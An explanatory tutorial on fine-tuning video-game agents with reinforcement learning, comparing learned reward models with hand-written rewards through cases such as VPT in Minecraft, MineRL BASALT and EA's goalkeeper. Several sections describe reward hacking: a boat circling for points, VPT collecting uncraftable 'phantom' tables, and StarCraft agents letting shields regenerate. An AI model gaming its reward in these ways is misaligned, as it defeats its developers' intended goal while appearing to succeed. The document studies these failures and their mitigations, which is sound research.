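# Fine-tuning game agents with reinforcement learning: a learned reward model or a hand-written reward

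## What the reward does in a game agent's last training stage

A game agent is a program that plays a video game, usually by reading the screen and choosing key presses, mouse movements or controller inputs. Studios want these agents as opponents, teammates and testers, and researchers use them to study how machines learn long chains of decisions. Many current agents first learn by copying recordings of human play. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, they play the game themselves and each attempt receives a score, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

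The reward is the only thing in the last stage of training that separates good play from bad, so the choice of its source matters. It can come from a short program that reads the game's own counters, or from a second neural network that has learned to score behaviour from people's judgments.

### The terms, in a small game

In Courier, an invented game, the player starts at a town gate with a parcel and must carry it to a lighthouse. Coins lie around the town, and private gardens fill the space between the roads. The designer wants an agent that delivers parcels as a considerate player would, which means keeping off the gardens.

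The agent's *policy* is the network that maps what the agent observes to its actions. It outputs a probability for each available action, and the agent picks one at random according to those probabilities. At the first crossing, for example, the policy might give the road 70% and the garden 30%. One recorded run of observations and actions is a *trajectory*, and a short piece of it is a clip. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the whole trajectory, which may arrive at any step, though many algorithms count later rewards slightly less. Since the policy and often the game involve chance, the same policy earns different returns on different runs, so reinforcement learning tries to increase the average return. Murphy (2024) states the aim in *Reinforcement Learning* as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

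### Why copying players is not enough

Imitation learning, also known as behavioural cloning, trains the policy to predict what human players did. At each moment of a recording the policy receives the observations so far and outputs its probabilities, and training reduces the loss

L = − Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

where aₜ is the action the player took at step t, o₁ to oₜ are the observations up to then, and π is the probability that the policy gave to that action. The loss is low when the policy expected what the player did. It contains no term for whether the action was any good. If 30% of the recorded players cut through the gardens, a perfectly trained policy cuts through them in about 30% of its runs. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, make the point about real recordings: an agent that imitates a broad population picks up the habits of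 its novices and its malicious players too.

The same property limits the model's skill. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove this for a simplified setting in which several experts all respond to the same situations. A model that fits their data perfectly reproduces the average of their action probabilities. Its expected reward is then the average of theirs, so it cannot exceed the best expert's.

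Lowering the sampling temperature can get an agent past this ceiling in limited cases. A lower temperature shifts probability toward the most likely actions, so the agent picks the most popular one nearly every time. This works like a majority vote, which cancels mistakes that the players do not share. Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on games between players with ratings up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature close to zero, the first two models played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their data. The third did not surpass its players, and further experiments suggested that a lack of diversity in the data was the obstacle. A majority vote also helps only when most players do what the designer wants. If 70% of Courier players had trampled the gardens, lowering the temperature would have produced an agent that tramples them almost every time.

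### The three stages

Developers train game agents with imitation first and reinforcement learning (RL) last, commonly in three stages. In the first stage, the policy imitates a large, varied set of gameplay data to learn the controls, what the game looks like and the usual ways of moving around. In the second, it imitates a smaller selection, such as successful runs at the task or demonstrations by the designer. In the third, the RL stage, it plays the game itself and learns to increase its reward.

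Gamer, an agent described in the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), was trained in three stages. It trained first on about 2,400 hours of gameplay from public collections and the role-playing game Honkai: Star Rail, then on about 1,000 hours of annotated play from that game alone, and finally by reinforcement learning with rewards verified by the game environment. On two side quests held out of training, its success at verified milestones rose from 34.4% and 47.9% after the first stage to 80.0% and 83.6% after the third. These gains combine the effects of the second and third stages, so they don't show how much the reward contributed.

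Training stages differ between agents. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) first teaches a vision-language model facts about Minecraft, then trains it by imitation. It uses reinforcement learning mainly to improve two skills that are still weak after imitation, which are moving the cursor precisely in menus and recovering from situations the demonstrations don't cover.

### One update of the policy

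A single step of the final RL stage runs as follows. The agent plays a batch of runs with its current policy, and the reward yields a return for each. Training compares each return with the batch average. It then raises the probability of the actions in the better runs and lowers the probability of those in the worse ones. For one trajectory τ the change is

θ ← θ + α · (R(τ) − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

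Here θ is the policy's weights, α the step size, R(τ) the return and b the batch average. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction of weight change that makes the action more probable. Without b, this update is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats REINFORCE's gradient formula as the foundation of almost all later methods that optimise a policy directly. Newer methods mostly add safeguards, for instance against moving too far in one step.

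The sum in this formula contains the same log-probabilities as the imitation loss. Imitation makes every recorded action more probable. Reinforcement learning uses the agent's own actions instead and weights each log-probability according to the reward. If the weight is negative, training makes the action less probable.

The weight is also crude because every action in a run shares it. If the agent walks correctly for nine streets and then drops the parcel in the harbour, the update discourages the correct walking too. Tang and colleagues encountered this problem in Minecraft and added comparisons between successful and failed runs that passed through matching situations, so that training could act on the segment where the runs diverged.

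### Why the last stage depends on the earlier ones

Suppose that reaching the lighthouse takes ten correct turns and that each crossing has four exits. An agent that moves at random arrives about once in a million runs. If the agent is rewarded only on delivery, every run in a batch of several hundred will almost certainly score zero. Then R(τ) equals b for every run, the change in the weights is zero, and the agent learns nothing, however long the designer spent on the reward. An agent that has learned from recordings to take the right exit 80% of the time arrives in about 11% of its runs, which gives the update successful runs to reinforce.

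The Minecraft agent in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) earned almost no reward when reinforcement learning started from random weights.

The condition applies to each behaviour separately, so overall competence is not enough. If the second stage uses only the fastest Courier runs, and those all cross the gardens, the policy may stop taking the road, and a reward for taking the road will then have no runs to reinforce. Jelley and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem in the game Bleeding Edge, where their agent was slow to learn a route that it rarely took from half of its starting points.

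### Two kinds of reward

An *external reward* comes from hand-written rules, which may use the game score, a count of items obtained or a scripted check for success. The reward can depend on anything its program can read, which may include information the policy never sees. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) describes a small model that learns to play browser games from the screen, a record of its own actions and timing information, while a separate score reader outside the agent supplies the reward. This kind of reward requires a suitable quantity to measure. The model's developers kept 395 of 2,522 candidate games, choosing those that were self-contained and had an identifiable score that changed often. The rules stay the same throughout a training run unless the designer stops to edit them.

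A *learned reward model* is a network trained to score behaviour. Its inputs are typically the observations in a trajectory or clip, roughly what a person watching would see. It learns to score from examples, most often preference labels, which record which of two pieces of behaviour a judge preferred. Developers can update the model while the agent trains by collecting labels on the agent's latest behaviour and fitting the model again. If they collect no new labels, it is a *frozen reward model*.

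Some projects could use either kind of reward. Tang and colleagues note that a vision-language model could have judged their agent's runs, but they chose feedback from the game environment because of cost and efficiency.

A hand-written reward and a learned reward model can both score the same Courier run. Suppose the hand-written reward gives 10 points for delivery and 1 point per coin, and the reward model is a network with an output between 0 and 1 that the designer trained by choosing between pairs of recorded deliveries. In one trajectory, the agent cuts across two gardens, picks up three coins and delivers the parcel. The hand-written reward returns 13, but the reward model returns 0.2 because the designer kept choosing the other run whenever a run damaged a garden. In a second trajectory, the agent keeps to the road, finds no coins and delivers the parcel. The hand-written reward returns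 10 and the reward model returns 0.9. The two rewards rank the runs in opposite orders, so the update formula will push the same policy in opposite directions depending on which of them supplies R(τ).

### The reward and the intended goal

On that pair of runs, the learned model's output matches the designer's judgment, but the script's does not. The *intended goal* is what the designer wants from the agent, whether or not any reward captures it, so it is distinct from both the model and the script.

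*Reward hacking* means gaining high reward through behaviour that fails the intended goal. It can happen with either kind of reward. Suppose that coins in Courier reappear after a minute. An agent training on the script may find that collecting 40 coins by circling the market earns more reward than any delivery. An agent training on the reward model may learn to stand on the road beside the gate until time runs out. The designer compared only deliveries, so the labels contained no information about runs without one, and the network may well give 0.95 to a courier that stands still and damages no garden.

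*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls the reward that training optimises the "proxy" and the reward that expresses the real objective the "true reward". A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. This condition is so strong that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can satisfy it only if one of them is constant. By that standard practically every useful reward is hackable, so the definition does not help in choosing between two of them.

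Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a more usable test for reward hacking and apply it to both learned and hand-written rewards. The test compares the trained agent with a base policy, which in the three-stage pipeline would naturally be the policy at the start of the final RL stage. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking has occurred if optimising such a proxy leaves the agent with less true reward than the base policy had. The definition therefore excludes rewards that were never related to the goal and agents that improve only a little.

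In one example, a few automated cars regulate traffic among human drivers, and average speed serves as a proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated under ordinary driving, but once reinforcement learning optimised speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became worse than under the base policy. A game agent's reward is most likely to look sound on recordings of human play or runs of the imitation policy, so a designer who checks it only against those can miss this kind of failure.

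### The KL penalty

If the reward is most trustworthy near the starting policy, one remedy is to charge the agent for leaving. The final RL stage then maximises

J(π) = E[R(τ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected return, and the second is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the current policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀. To compute it, take the ratio of each run's probability under π to its probability under π₀, and average the logarithm of that ratio over runs of π. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

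For a game without chance events, the best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each trajectory by exp(R(τ)/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose that every Courier run is one of the two deliveries above, that the starting policy crosses the gardens 30% of the time, and that the script gives a reward of 13 for the garden run and 10 for the other. The share of garden runs rises to about 37% with β at 10, 90% with β at 1, and 99.99% with β at 0.3. A large β keeps the agent close to the policy it learned by imitation, including its strengths and faults, while with a small β the reward determines nearly all of its behavior. At every setting the agent crosses the gardens more often than before, because β controls only how far the policy moves and the script still sets the direction. As in the earlier point about exploration, a trajectory with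 a starting probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its return.

The penalty also helps preserve skills whose reward comes late. An agent that earns its first points by chopping wood can lose the ability to smelt iron before it reaches a furnace. Baker and colleagues found with VPT that too small a β fails to protect such skills and too large a β blocks learning, so they started with a high value and lowered it during training.

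*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work on language models leaves out the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues still keep the agent near the base policy but measure the distance differently. The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions, and a small change in those can lead an agent into situations that the base policy hardly ever reached. The researchers propose using chi-squared divergence to compare how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. In their experiments, penalties of this kind gave higher true reward in every environment. In some environments, they found it difficult to tune a penalty on action probabilities so that it stopped the hacking and still let the agent improve.

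## Deciding whether the goal can be written as a program

The Courier script ranked the two deliveries in the wrong order because it had no term for gardens. If the game's code marks the garden plots, the designer can subtract 5 points for each garden the agent crosses. The garden run's score then drops from 13 to 3, the road run's stays at 10, and nobody has to label anything. The choice gets harder when no such line of code is possible, or when the designer doesn't know which line to write. That happens for at least five reasons, which need different remedies.

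### Five kinds of goal that are hard to script

In the simplest case, success is clear but the program cannot read the game's internal state. MineRL BASALT, a Minecraft competition that ran in 2021 and 2022, created this situation on purpose. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) sets out four tasks, each with an English description and no reward function. The rules barred teams from extracting extra information from the simulator, even whether the player was in a village, because the real world has no such flags. A scripted reward then needs a detector that works from the screen, and a learned one needs examples of success and failure, so both require labelled images. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that KAIROS, the winning team in 2021,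 used about 82,000 labelled images to train a network to recognise caves, water, animals and other scenery. KAIROS used the network to steer the agent, but a reward would need something similar. A studio with the game's source code can write the check directly, without labelled images.

A program may also be able to detect success that is too rare for an agent to learn from. BASALT's second year included a practice task, crafting a diamond shovel, that a program can verify. An agent rewarded only for the shovel would almost never score, so the environment also rewards each new stage on the way to it, a technique called reward shaping. *Efficient Interactive Learning* (Swamy, 2026) separates exploration, or reaching the right outcomes, from specification, or knowing whether an outcome was good. Rare success is an exploration problem. A reward model helps with it only if judges can tell which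 of two failed runs came closer. When the steps are as well known as a crafting recipe, a hand-written reward has the advantage.

Style and human-likeness are harder to write as a program. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* contrasts a stealth game, whose agents should creep along the edges of buildings, with a game about cyborg warriors, whose agents should charge through the scene. A hand-written reward for stealth has to use measurable stand-ins, such as speed or distance from a wall, while a reward model learns from comparisons made by someone whose taste the agent should satisfy. Which is better depends on how much of the style a few stand-ins capture, and each approach has done better in some experiments.

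Some goals are given as free-form language. One BASALT task, reprinted in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), is to build a house in the style of the village, in an appropriate place, without harming the village, and then give a brief tour of it. A script would have to define a house, a style, an appropriate place and harm, and the next instruction would need another script. In *BEDD*, a dataset from the same competition, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) warn that an agent could easily exploit a simple substitute such as a count of right mouse clicks, which they use only for monitoring, as a rough measure of blocks placed. A learned reward has the advantage here if somebody supplies judgments for each instruction or the model can take the instruction as an input.

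Finally, several outcomes may count as success when the designer wants only one. Jelley and colleagues tested this case in Bleeding Edge, where players leave the starting island by one of three jump pads. The researchers wanted the agent to use one particular pad. After fine-tuning on successful human runs, it reached a pad in 89% of attempts, but these were spread fairly evenly over the three. If the agent's coordinates are available, a script is the better choice, because the reward is a single comparison of positions. The researchers restricted themselves to pixels and trained a reward model instead. About 100 comparisons, which they equate to less than an hour of labelling, gave the model over 90% accuracy on new runs. However, the labels came from a rule with access to the pad the agent had reached, rather than from people. The experiment shows that a network can recover a clear rule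 from video, but human labels might be messier.

### What each reward does well

| Property | External reward | Learned reward model | Usual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Exact for whatever it measures | Approximates its labels, with some errors | External |
| Cost per query | A few operations | A pass through a network, sometimes as large as the policy | External |
| Auditability | A programmer can read every term | Only tests on examples reveal what it rewards | External |
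| Coverage | What its author thought to measure | What judges noticed and the network can detect | Learned |
| Labelling cost | None, but it takes expert and programming time | From under an hour to hundreds of hours | External for simple goals |
| Validity on behaviour never seen before | Same rule, which may no longer match the goal | Unreliable until new labels arrive | Neither |

A learned reward is attractive mainly because it can cover more of the goal than a hand-written check. In the waterfall task, agents had to make a waterfall and then take a scenic picture of it. Milani and colleagues found that the agent from GoUp, the 2022 winning team, made waterfalls almost as often as humans but did badly on everything else, including the choice of location and the quality of the picture. A yes-or-no check for a waterfall would not have detected these weaknesses.

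The time needed to label a comparison depends mostly on what the judges have to watch and write. The BEDD judges spent 273 hours on 3,049 comparisons, or more than five minutes each, because they watched longer videos, answered several further questions and justified every choice in writing. The comparisons in Bleeding Edge, where a good run lasts about ten seconds, would take well under a minute each. Even at that speed, people could not realistically score every run of the final RL stage, which in Bleeding Edge lasted 9,600 episodes. A reward model trained on a small number of human judgments can score every run.

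Both hand-written and learned rewards can fail on unfamiliar behaviour. Shah and colleagues argue that the basic mistake is to treat a reward function as the definition of the best behaviour in every possible situation, when it is only evidence of what the designer wanted. Their example is an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled forever collecting bonus points and never finished the race. The scoring rule was still exact, but it no longer measured racing. A designer who reads a hand-written reward has some chance of spotting such a loophole beforehand, while a learned reward network has no comparable code to read.

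### Can people recognise what they cannot define?

The main argument for learned rewards has three premises: people can recognise good behaviour that they cannot define, their judgments are consistent enough to fit a model to, and the fitted model stays accurate as the agent changes.

People can often tell good play from bad. BASALT's judges watched pairs of videos and chose the better one, and their choices put two expert human players far ahead, with normalised scores of 2.43 and 2.17, against 0.73 for the best agent and −1.35 for random actions. Checking can also be much simpler than doing. In a maze, a reward only has to encode where the exit is, while a player has to know the way there from every position. Swamy found that learning a reward model first and then using reinforcement learning beat training a language model directly on the same preferences. The gain almost vanished when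 the task was to write two-word summaries, which are hardly easier to check than to write.

It is less clear how often people cannot define what they like. Microsoft Research started with an agent that took the shortest path around two walls and scraped along them. The designer wanted a more central path. A scripted penalty for being near a wall, weighted too heavily, pushed the agent too far out. The researchers then showed the designer pairs of short clips, trained a reward network on the choices, added its output to the task reward and repeated the process on the agent's new behaviour. They got the behaviour they wanted with 50 comparisons.

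The researchers' first attempt to combine the rewards failed because the style reward outweighed the task reward. In one demonstration of this reward hacking, the agent ignores its goal and goes to the point farthest from the walls. Subtracting the previous step's style reward from the current one helped, because the agent then gains nothing by staying in a high-scoring place. The researchers also let the designer set a minimum task performance, such as reaching the goal within 15 seconds, and automatically adjusted the weight on style to meet it. With the strictest minimum, the agent had no time to spare and stayed close to the walls.

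This is good evidence that comparisons can save a designer from tuning weights by hand. It is weaker evidence that the style could not be written as a program, because the researchers measured success by the average distance from the nearest wall, which can be computed in one line of code. They had not yet run a study with working designers.

Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, used a hand-written reward to make a game agent move more like a human. They watched two earlier agents that people could easily tell from human players and saw that the agents swung the camera wildly, hit walls and moved slowly. They wrote a penalty for each fault and gave the new agent finer turning controls. Judges' median accuracy at picking out the human fell from 0.83 with the earlier agents to 0.50 with the new one, the same as guessing. The turning controls may account for part of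 that change. Still, the judges' written reasons were mostly about a few things, such as smooth movement and heading purposefully for the goal, and a program can measure at least some of them.

### EA's goalkeeper

Electronic Arts used the same approach in a commercial game. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes training the system that positions the goalkeeper in EA SPORTS FC 25. The team asked a professional goalkeeper how a real one would act in a set of training situations and turned the answers into a reward with three parts. The agent earns reward for saving the ball and for staying near the line between the ball and the centre of the goal, and loses reward for jittery movement. The penalties matter because a human goalkeeper has to conserve energy, while an agent with unlimited stamina can stop more shots by dashing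 about. Early versions easily beat the game's existing goalkeeper but jittered so much that they were neither believable nor fun to play against.

The final agent saved 73% of shots in an automatic test, against 66% for the existing goalkeeper. An experienced player also played 400 short games. The researchers picked one of the two goalkeepers at random for each game and did not tell the player which. The new goalkeeper conceded in 25% of its games and the old one in 29%, and the player called the new one's movement much more realistic. EA adopted the method for the latest release in the series.

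The evidence that the agent is human-like is weaker than the evidence on saves, because it comes from a few experts and playtesters, and the agent still moves more noisily than the system it replaced. EA also did not train the same goalkeeper on a learned reward, so nobody knows whether that would have worked better. But the case does show that a reward for human-like behaviour can be written by hand under favourable conditions. The program could read positions and velocities directly from the game engine, the agent had one narrow job, and football already had terms for good goalkeeping. The task of building a house in the style of the village has none of these advantages.

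The project still relied on human judgment, which came from conversations and testing instead of preference labels. The team kept a suite of 344 test situations and added a new one whenever a tester found a problem. This takes a lot of expert time, but it produces rules and tests that other people can read.

### Are the judgments consistent enough?

Human judges' consistency varies with the question and the setting. BASALT's judges called 80% of comparisons a draw in 2021 and between 28% and 44% in 2022, depending on the task. The agents had improved, but the organisers had also switched from a small pool of contractors to a crowdsourcing platform, so the cause of the drop is uncertain. The organisers discarded 417 low-quality answers in 2022, even though they had admitted only workers with excellent records who passed a Minecraft quiz.

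Different groups of people can judge the same agents differently. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021), two groups of 30 people compared the same two agents for human-likeness. The first group favoured one of them 78% of the time, and the second group favoured it 62% of the time. Although the researchers had matched the characteristics of the videos across the groups, they suspect that the other videos each group saw affected its judgments. The wording of the question can matter too. In *Navigates Like Me*, some judges took "human-like" to mean moving like a real person, and others took it to mean moving like a person with a controller.

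Pooling several judges' preferences can produce a ranking that no reward model can fit. Suppose one designer ranks three walking styles A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model gives each style a single number, and no three numbers can match all three majorities. Putting one designer in charge of style avoids this problem, though one person can still be inconsistent from day to day.

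### Does the model stay right as the agent changes?

A classifier that can tell human play from agent play may still be a poor reward for human-like play. Devlin and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish human players' runs from agents' runs. The best classified 85% of new runs correctly, but all of them did poorly at predicting which of two agents people would find more human-like. Reinforcement learning depends on that kind of comparison because it ranks an agent's own runs against each other. The training labels recorded only whether a human or an agent produced each run, so a model trained on people's preferences might do better. Devlin and colleagues advise against using their classifiers as rewards because an agent can learn to exploit a fixed classifier.

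In the 2021 BASALT competition, the third-placed team, NotYourRL, trained a reward model that predicted its labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks. But the agent's behaviour did not visibly improve, and the team left the model out of its submission. For lack of time, the team had generated the labels automatically, using rules such as preferring human clips to the agent's and later clips to earlier ones. Those rules are easy to learn but carry little information about how to build a house. Human labels do not guarantee a useful reward model either, and have misled agents in some Atari games.

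In 2022, two teams trained rewards on human preferences and scored −0.36 and −0.38, about the same as the organisers' imitation baseline at −0.32. GoUp won with hand-written routines, such as fixed sequences of actions for putting up walls and doors, combined with trained image detectors and an imitation-trained policy for moving around. Writing the behaviour turned out to be easier than specifying a reward for it. The organisers limited retraining of finalists to four days on one modest graphics card and ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks, and today's models are far stronger, so these results are weak evidence of what a learned reward could achieve now. Still, they show that a learned reward is not always the best way to solve a task that lacks an obvious reward function.

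### Questions to answer before training

- **Can the reward code read whatever decides success?** If so, start with a script. If it has only the screen, estimate how many labelled images a detector would need.
- **Does the imitation-trained policy ever succeed?** A few hundred runs will give a good idea. If none succeeds, the agent needs better demonstrations or intermediate rewards, whichever kind of final reward the designer prefers.
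- **Can an expert explain why one run is better than another?** Have the expert rank twenty recorded runs and compare the order with that of a draft script. A reason that keeps coming up, such as hitting walls, can become a term in the script. If the expert has firm preferences and no reasons, collect labels.
- **Do the judges agree with each other, and with themselves a week later?** Fifty repeated pairs, shown among different clips the second time, are a cheap test. If agreement is poor, reword the question or put one person in charge.
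- **Who will label the agent's new behaviour halfway through training?** If nobody will, the reward model stays frozen while the agent moves away from the runs it learned from.
- **What will measure success independently of the reward?** EA had its test situations and a player who didn't know which goalkeeper was which. A designer who has only the training reward cannot tell improvement from reward hacking.

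## Fine-tuning on a hand-written reward

Crafting a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft suits a hand-written reward because a program can check the player's inventory for the item, and players know every step towards it. But proficient players usually need more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to craft one. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers chose this goal to test VPT, the agent that earned almost nothing when reinforcement learning started from random weights. They published the whole reward and much of what went wrong, so VPT is a useful case to study in detail, even though Minecraft agents have since advanced.

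### How VPT reached its final stage

VPT took a small image of the game as input and acted 20 times a second. In the first stage, it was trained to imitate about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet. Such videos don't record which keys the player pressed, so Baker and colleagues paid contractors to play with a recorder running and trained a separate network on 1,962 hours of their play. This network supplied the missing labels by inferring each action from the frames before and after it. The resulting policy was the base model.

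In the second stage, the researchers trained the base model further on videos whose descriptions suggested the start of a new world. The resulting early-game model made crafting tables 2.5 times as often as the base model but showed no new skills. In the final RL stage, the agent had ten minutes in a new world to obtain a diamond pickaxe. Training ran for six days on 80 graphics processors and covered about 1.4 million episodes.

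### Working backwards from the pickaxe

A reward for the diamond pickaxe alone would have been zero in almost every episode, so the researchers also rewarded the items needed along the way. They listed these items by working backward from the pickaxe. A diamond pickaxe requires three diamonds and two sticks, mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, the iron pickaxe has its own ingredients, and so on down to the first logs. They also added coal and torches, which help with smelting and with seeing underground, and a few spare logs.

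Items fall into four tiers, with base rewards of 1, 2, 4 and 8, based roughly on how late players obtain them. The researchers divided each item's base reward by the number of that item they wanted the agent to obtain. Without that division, 20 planks would have earned 20 times as much as a crafting table, and the agent might have concentrated on planks.

| Item | Quantity rewarded | Reward per item | Total available |
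|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Stick | 16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Torch | 16 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Diamond | No limit | 8/3 | 8 for the first three |
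| Diamond pickaxe | No limit | 8 | 8 for the first |

An episode that collects everything on the list, with three diamonds and one diamond pickaxe, earns 40. The limits on quantity keep the agent from earning reward indefinitely by chopping wood. The researchers set no limit on diamonds and diamond pickaxes so that the agent would continue after its first success.

Some of these values were guesses, but they turned out not to matter because the trained agent rarely placed torches, smelted with coal or gathered the spare logs. A more serious problem was that the quickest way to earn one reward can make the next one harder to earn. Once the agent has a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to earn the cobblestone reward is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind. But the next item, a stone pickaxe, requires a crafting table. Picking up the table first delays the cobblestone reward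 by a few seconds but lets the agent make the stone pickaxe immediately afterwards.

### Why the agent needed a KL penalty

Many reinforcement learning systems add a small bonus for randomness, so that an agent with no reason to prefer any action keeps trying all of them. Random key presses achieve very little in Minecraft, where taking a single log requires about 60 attack actions in a row. Baker and colleagues replaced the bonus with a KL penalty, so that an agent without a reward to guide it would fall back on what human players tend to do. They added this term to the training loss:

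ρ · KL(π₀ ‖ π)

Here π₀ is the policy at the start of the RL stage, π is the current policy and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The two policies are in the opposite order from the KL penalty in J(π), and the order affects which changes are penalized most heavily. If π₀ opens the furnace 5% of the time in some situation and training leads the agent never to open it, KL(π ‖ π₀) rises by only about 0.05, because it averages over the new policy's actions. KL(π₀ ‖ π) averages over the old policy's actions, so it grows without limit as the probability of the abandoned action approaches zero. KL(π₀ ‖ π) is therefore better suited to protecting skills whose reward comes late.

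The researchers started ρ at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each of roughly 4,000 training iterations, so it ended at about 0.027.

### What the reward achieved

Reinforcement learning from the base model raised the average reward to about 13. The wood and stone items are worth 8 together and iron ore another 4, so this is roughly the reward for an agent that mines iron but does not smelt it, which is as far as this agent got. When training started from the early-game model, the average reached 25.

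Without the KL penalty, the early-game model stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes. It collected logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, which it could already obtain before RL and which earn a total reward of at most 4. It had probably forgotten the later skills. The researchers tested five learning rates for this version and reported the best, because at the standard rate it did not even learn to collect logs.

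The full agent made iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for human players with the same goal. But it made the diamond pickaxe, its actual goal, in only 2.5% of episodes, while humans did so in 12%. About four in five of the humans who found a diamond went on to make the pickaxe, compared with about one in eight of the agent's diamond runs. The agent averaged a reward of 25 out of 40 despite rarely reaching its goal. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between versions would mean little, but the gap between rewards of 13 and 25 is not small.

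The item rewards worked only because the agent could already do many of the steps. Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues (2021), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games*, tried a similar rule on Minecraft agents trained from scratch with simplified controls. They rewarded every required item up to the quantity needed and trained a separate agent for each item. The average score rose only from 3.8 to 4.5. When they also replaced the crafting steps with fixed sequences of actions, the average rose to 33.5.

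### Where Minecraft stands now

A diamond is no longer an unusual achievement for agents that write programs. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four general-purpose coding agents into a new world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. They wrote short programs for Mineflayer, a software library that reports the state of the game and carries out actions such as digging or walking to a point, so they neither saw pixels nor pressed keys.

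Tools that locate ore the player has never seen can make finding diamonds much easier. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by running the same language-model agents with and without access to hidden blocks. With access, three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 76% to 94% of one-hour runs. When the tools could use only what the agent had seen or touched, those models succeeded in 32% to 40% of runs, and the strongest model tested succeeded in 72%.

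Playing from pixels with a mouse and keyboard is a different task, and the results are hard to compare. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) still described VPT as the strongest published mouse-and-keyboard agent for Minecraft. The paper's own agent, Dreamer 4, trained without playing the game. It learned from 2,541 hours of the VPT contractors' recordings and then practised inside a neural network that predicts how the game will respond. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 60-minute episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%. VPT's success rates are much higher, but it had practised in the real game for 1.4 million episodes.

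### Reward for items the agent never made

VPT also exploited its reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems behaving in ways their developers did not expect, including one about the VPT run that started from the base model. Minecraft's recipe book lists the items a player can craft. If the player clicks on an item and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills up, the item still appears in the inventory. The player spends no materials but cannot use the item.

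The game did not count this as crafting, but the reward program detected a new item and rewarded the agent for obtaining it. The agent learned to collect the reward for a crafting table this way. It then had no working table on which to make a wooden pickaxe, which every later item on the list required.

VPT's researchers suspect that this was the main reason training from the base model went badly. It can't fully explain the published result, because the 2022 paper reports that the agent trained from the base model mined iron ore, which takes a real stone pickaxe. The paper suggests instead that the base model was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had the materials. Both problems may have contributed.

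The early-game model did not settle on this trick. Its training data included many players making real crafting tables, so it was more likely to make one itself and go on to the items that require one. A phantom table earns 1 point immediately, while those items are worth up to 36. Once the agent reached them often enough, making real tables earned more than the trick. The flaw remained in the reward, but the better starting policy kept the agent from exploiting it. A reward based on the game's record of crafting events, instead of the contents of the inventory, would have given no points for phantom items.

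### Why intermediate rewards invite exploitation

A designer who adds an intermediate reward assumes that some event means progress. Reinforcement learning is good at finding situations where the event happens without progress, often because of details of the game that the designer did not consider when writing the reward.

OpenAI's researchers trained the CoastRunners boat on the game's own score, which they expected to reflect finishing the race. Instead, the boat circled endlessly in a lagoon, hitting three targets that reappeared each time it came round. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average. Dharna and colleagues point out that the reward rule only half explains this behavior. On a track without the lagoon, the same rule would probably not have taught the boat to circle forever.

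The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit, had a similar problem. Its designers rewarded the agents for damaging the enemy's health or shields. An enemy can lose only so much health before it dies, but the shields of one race, the Protoss, regenerate. The agents learned to avoid killing Protoss units, let their shields recover and then damage them again.

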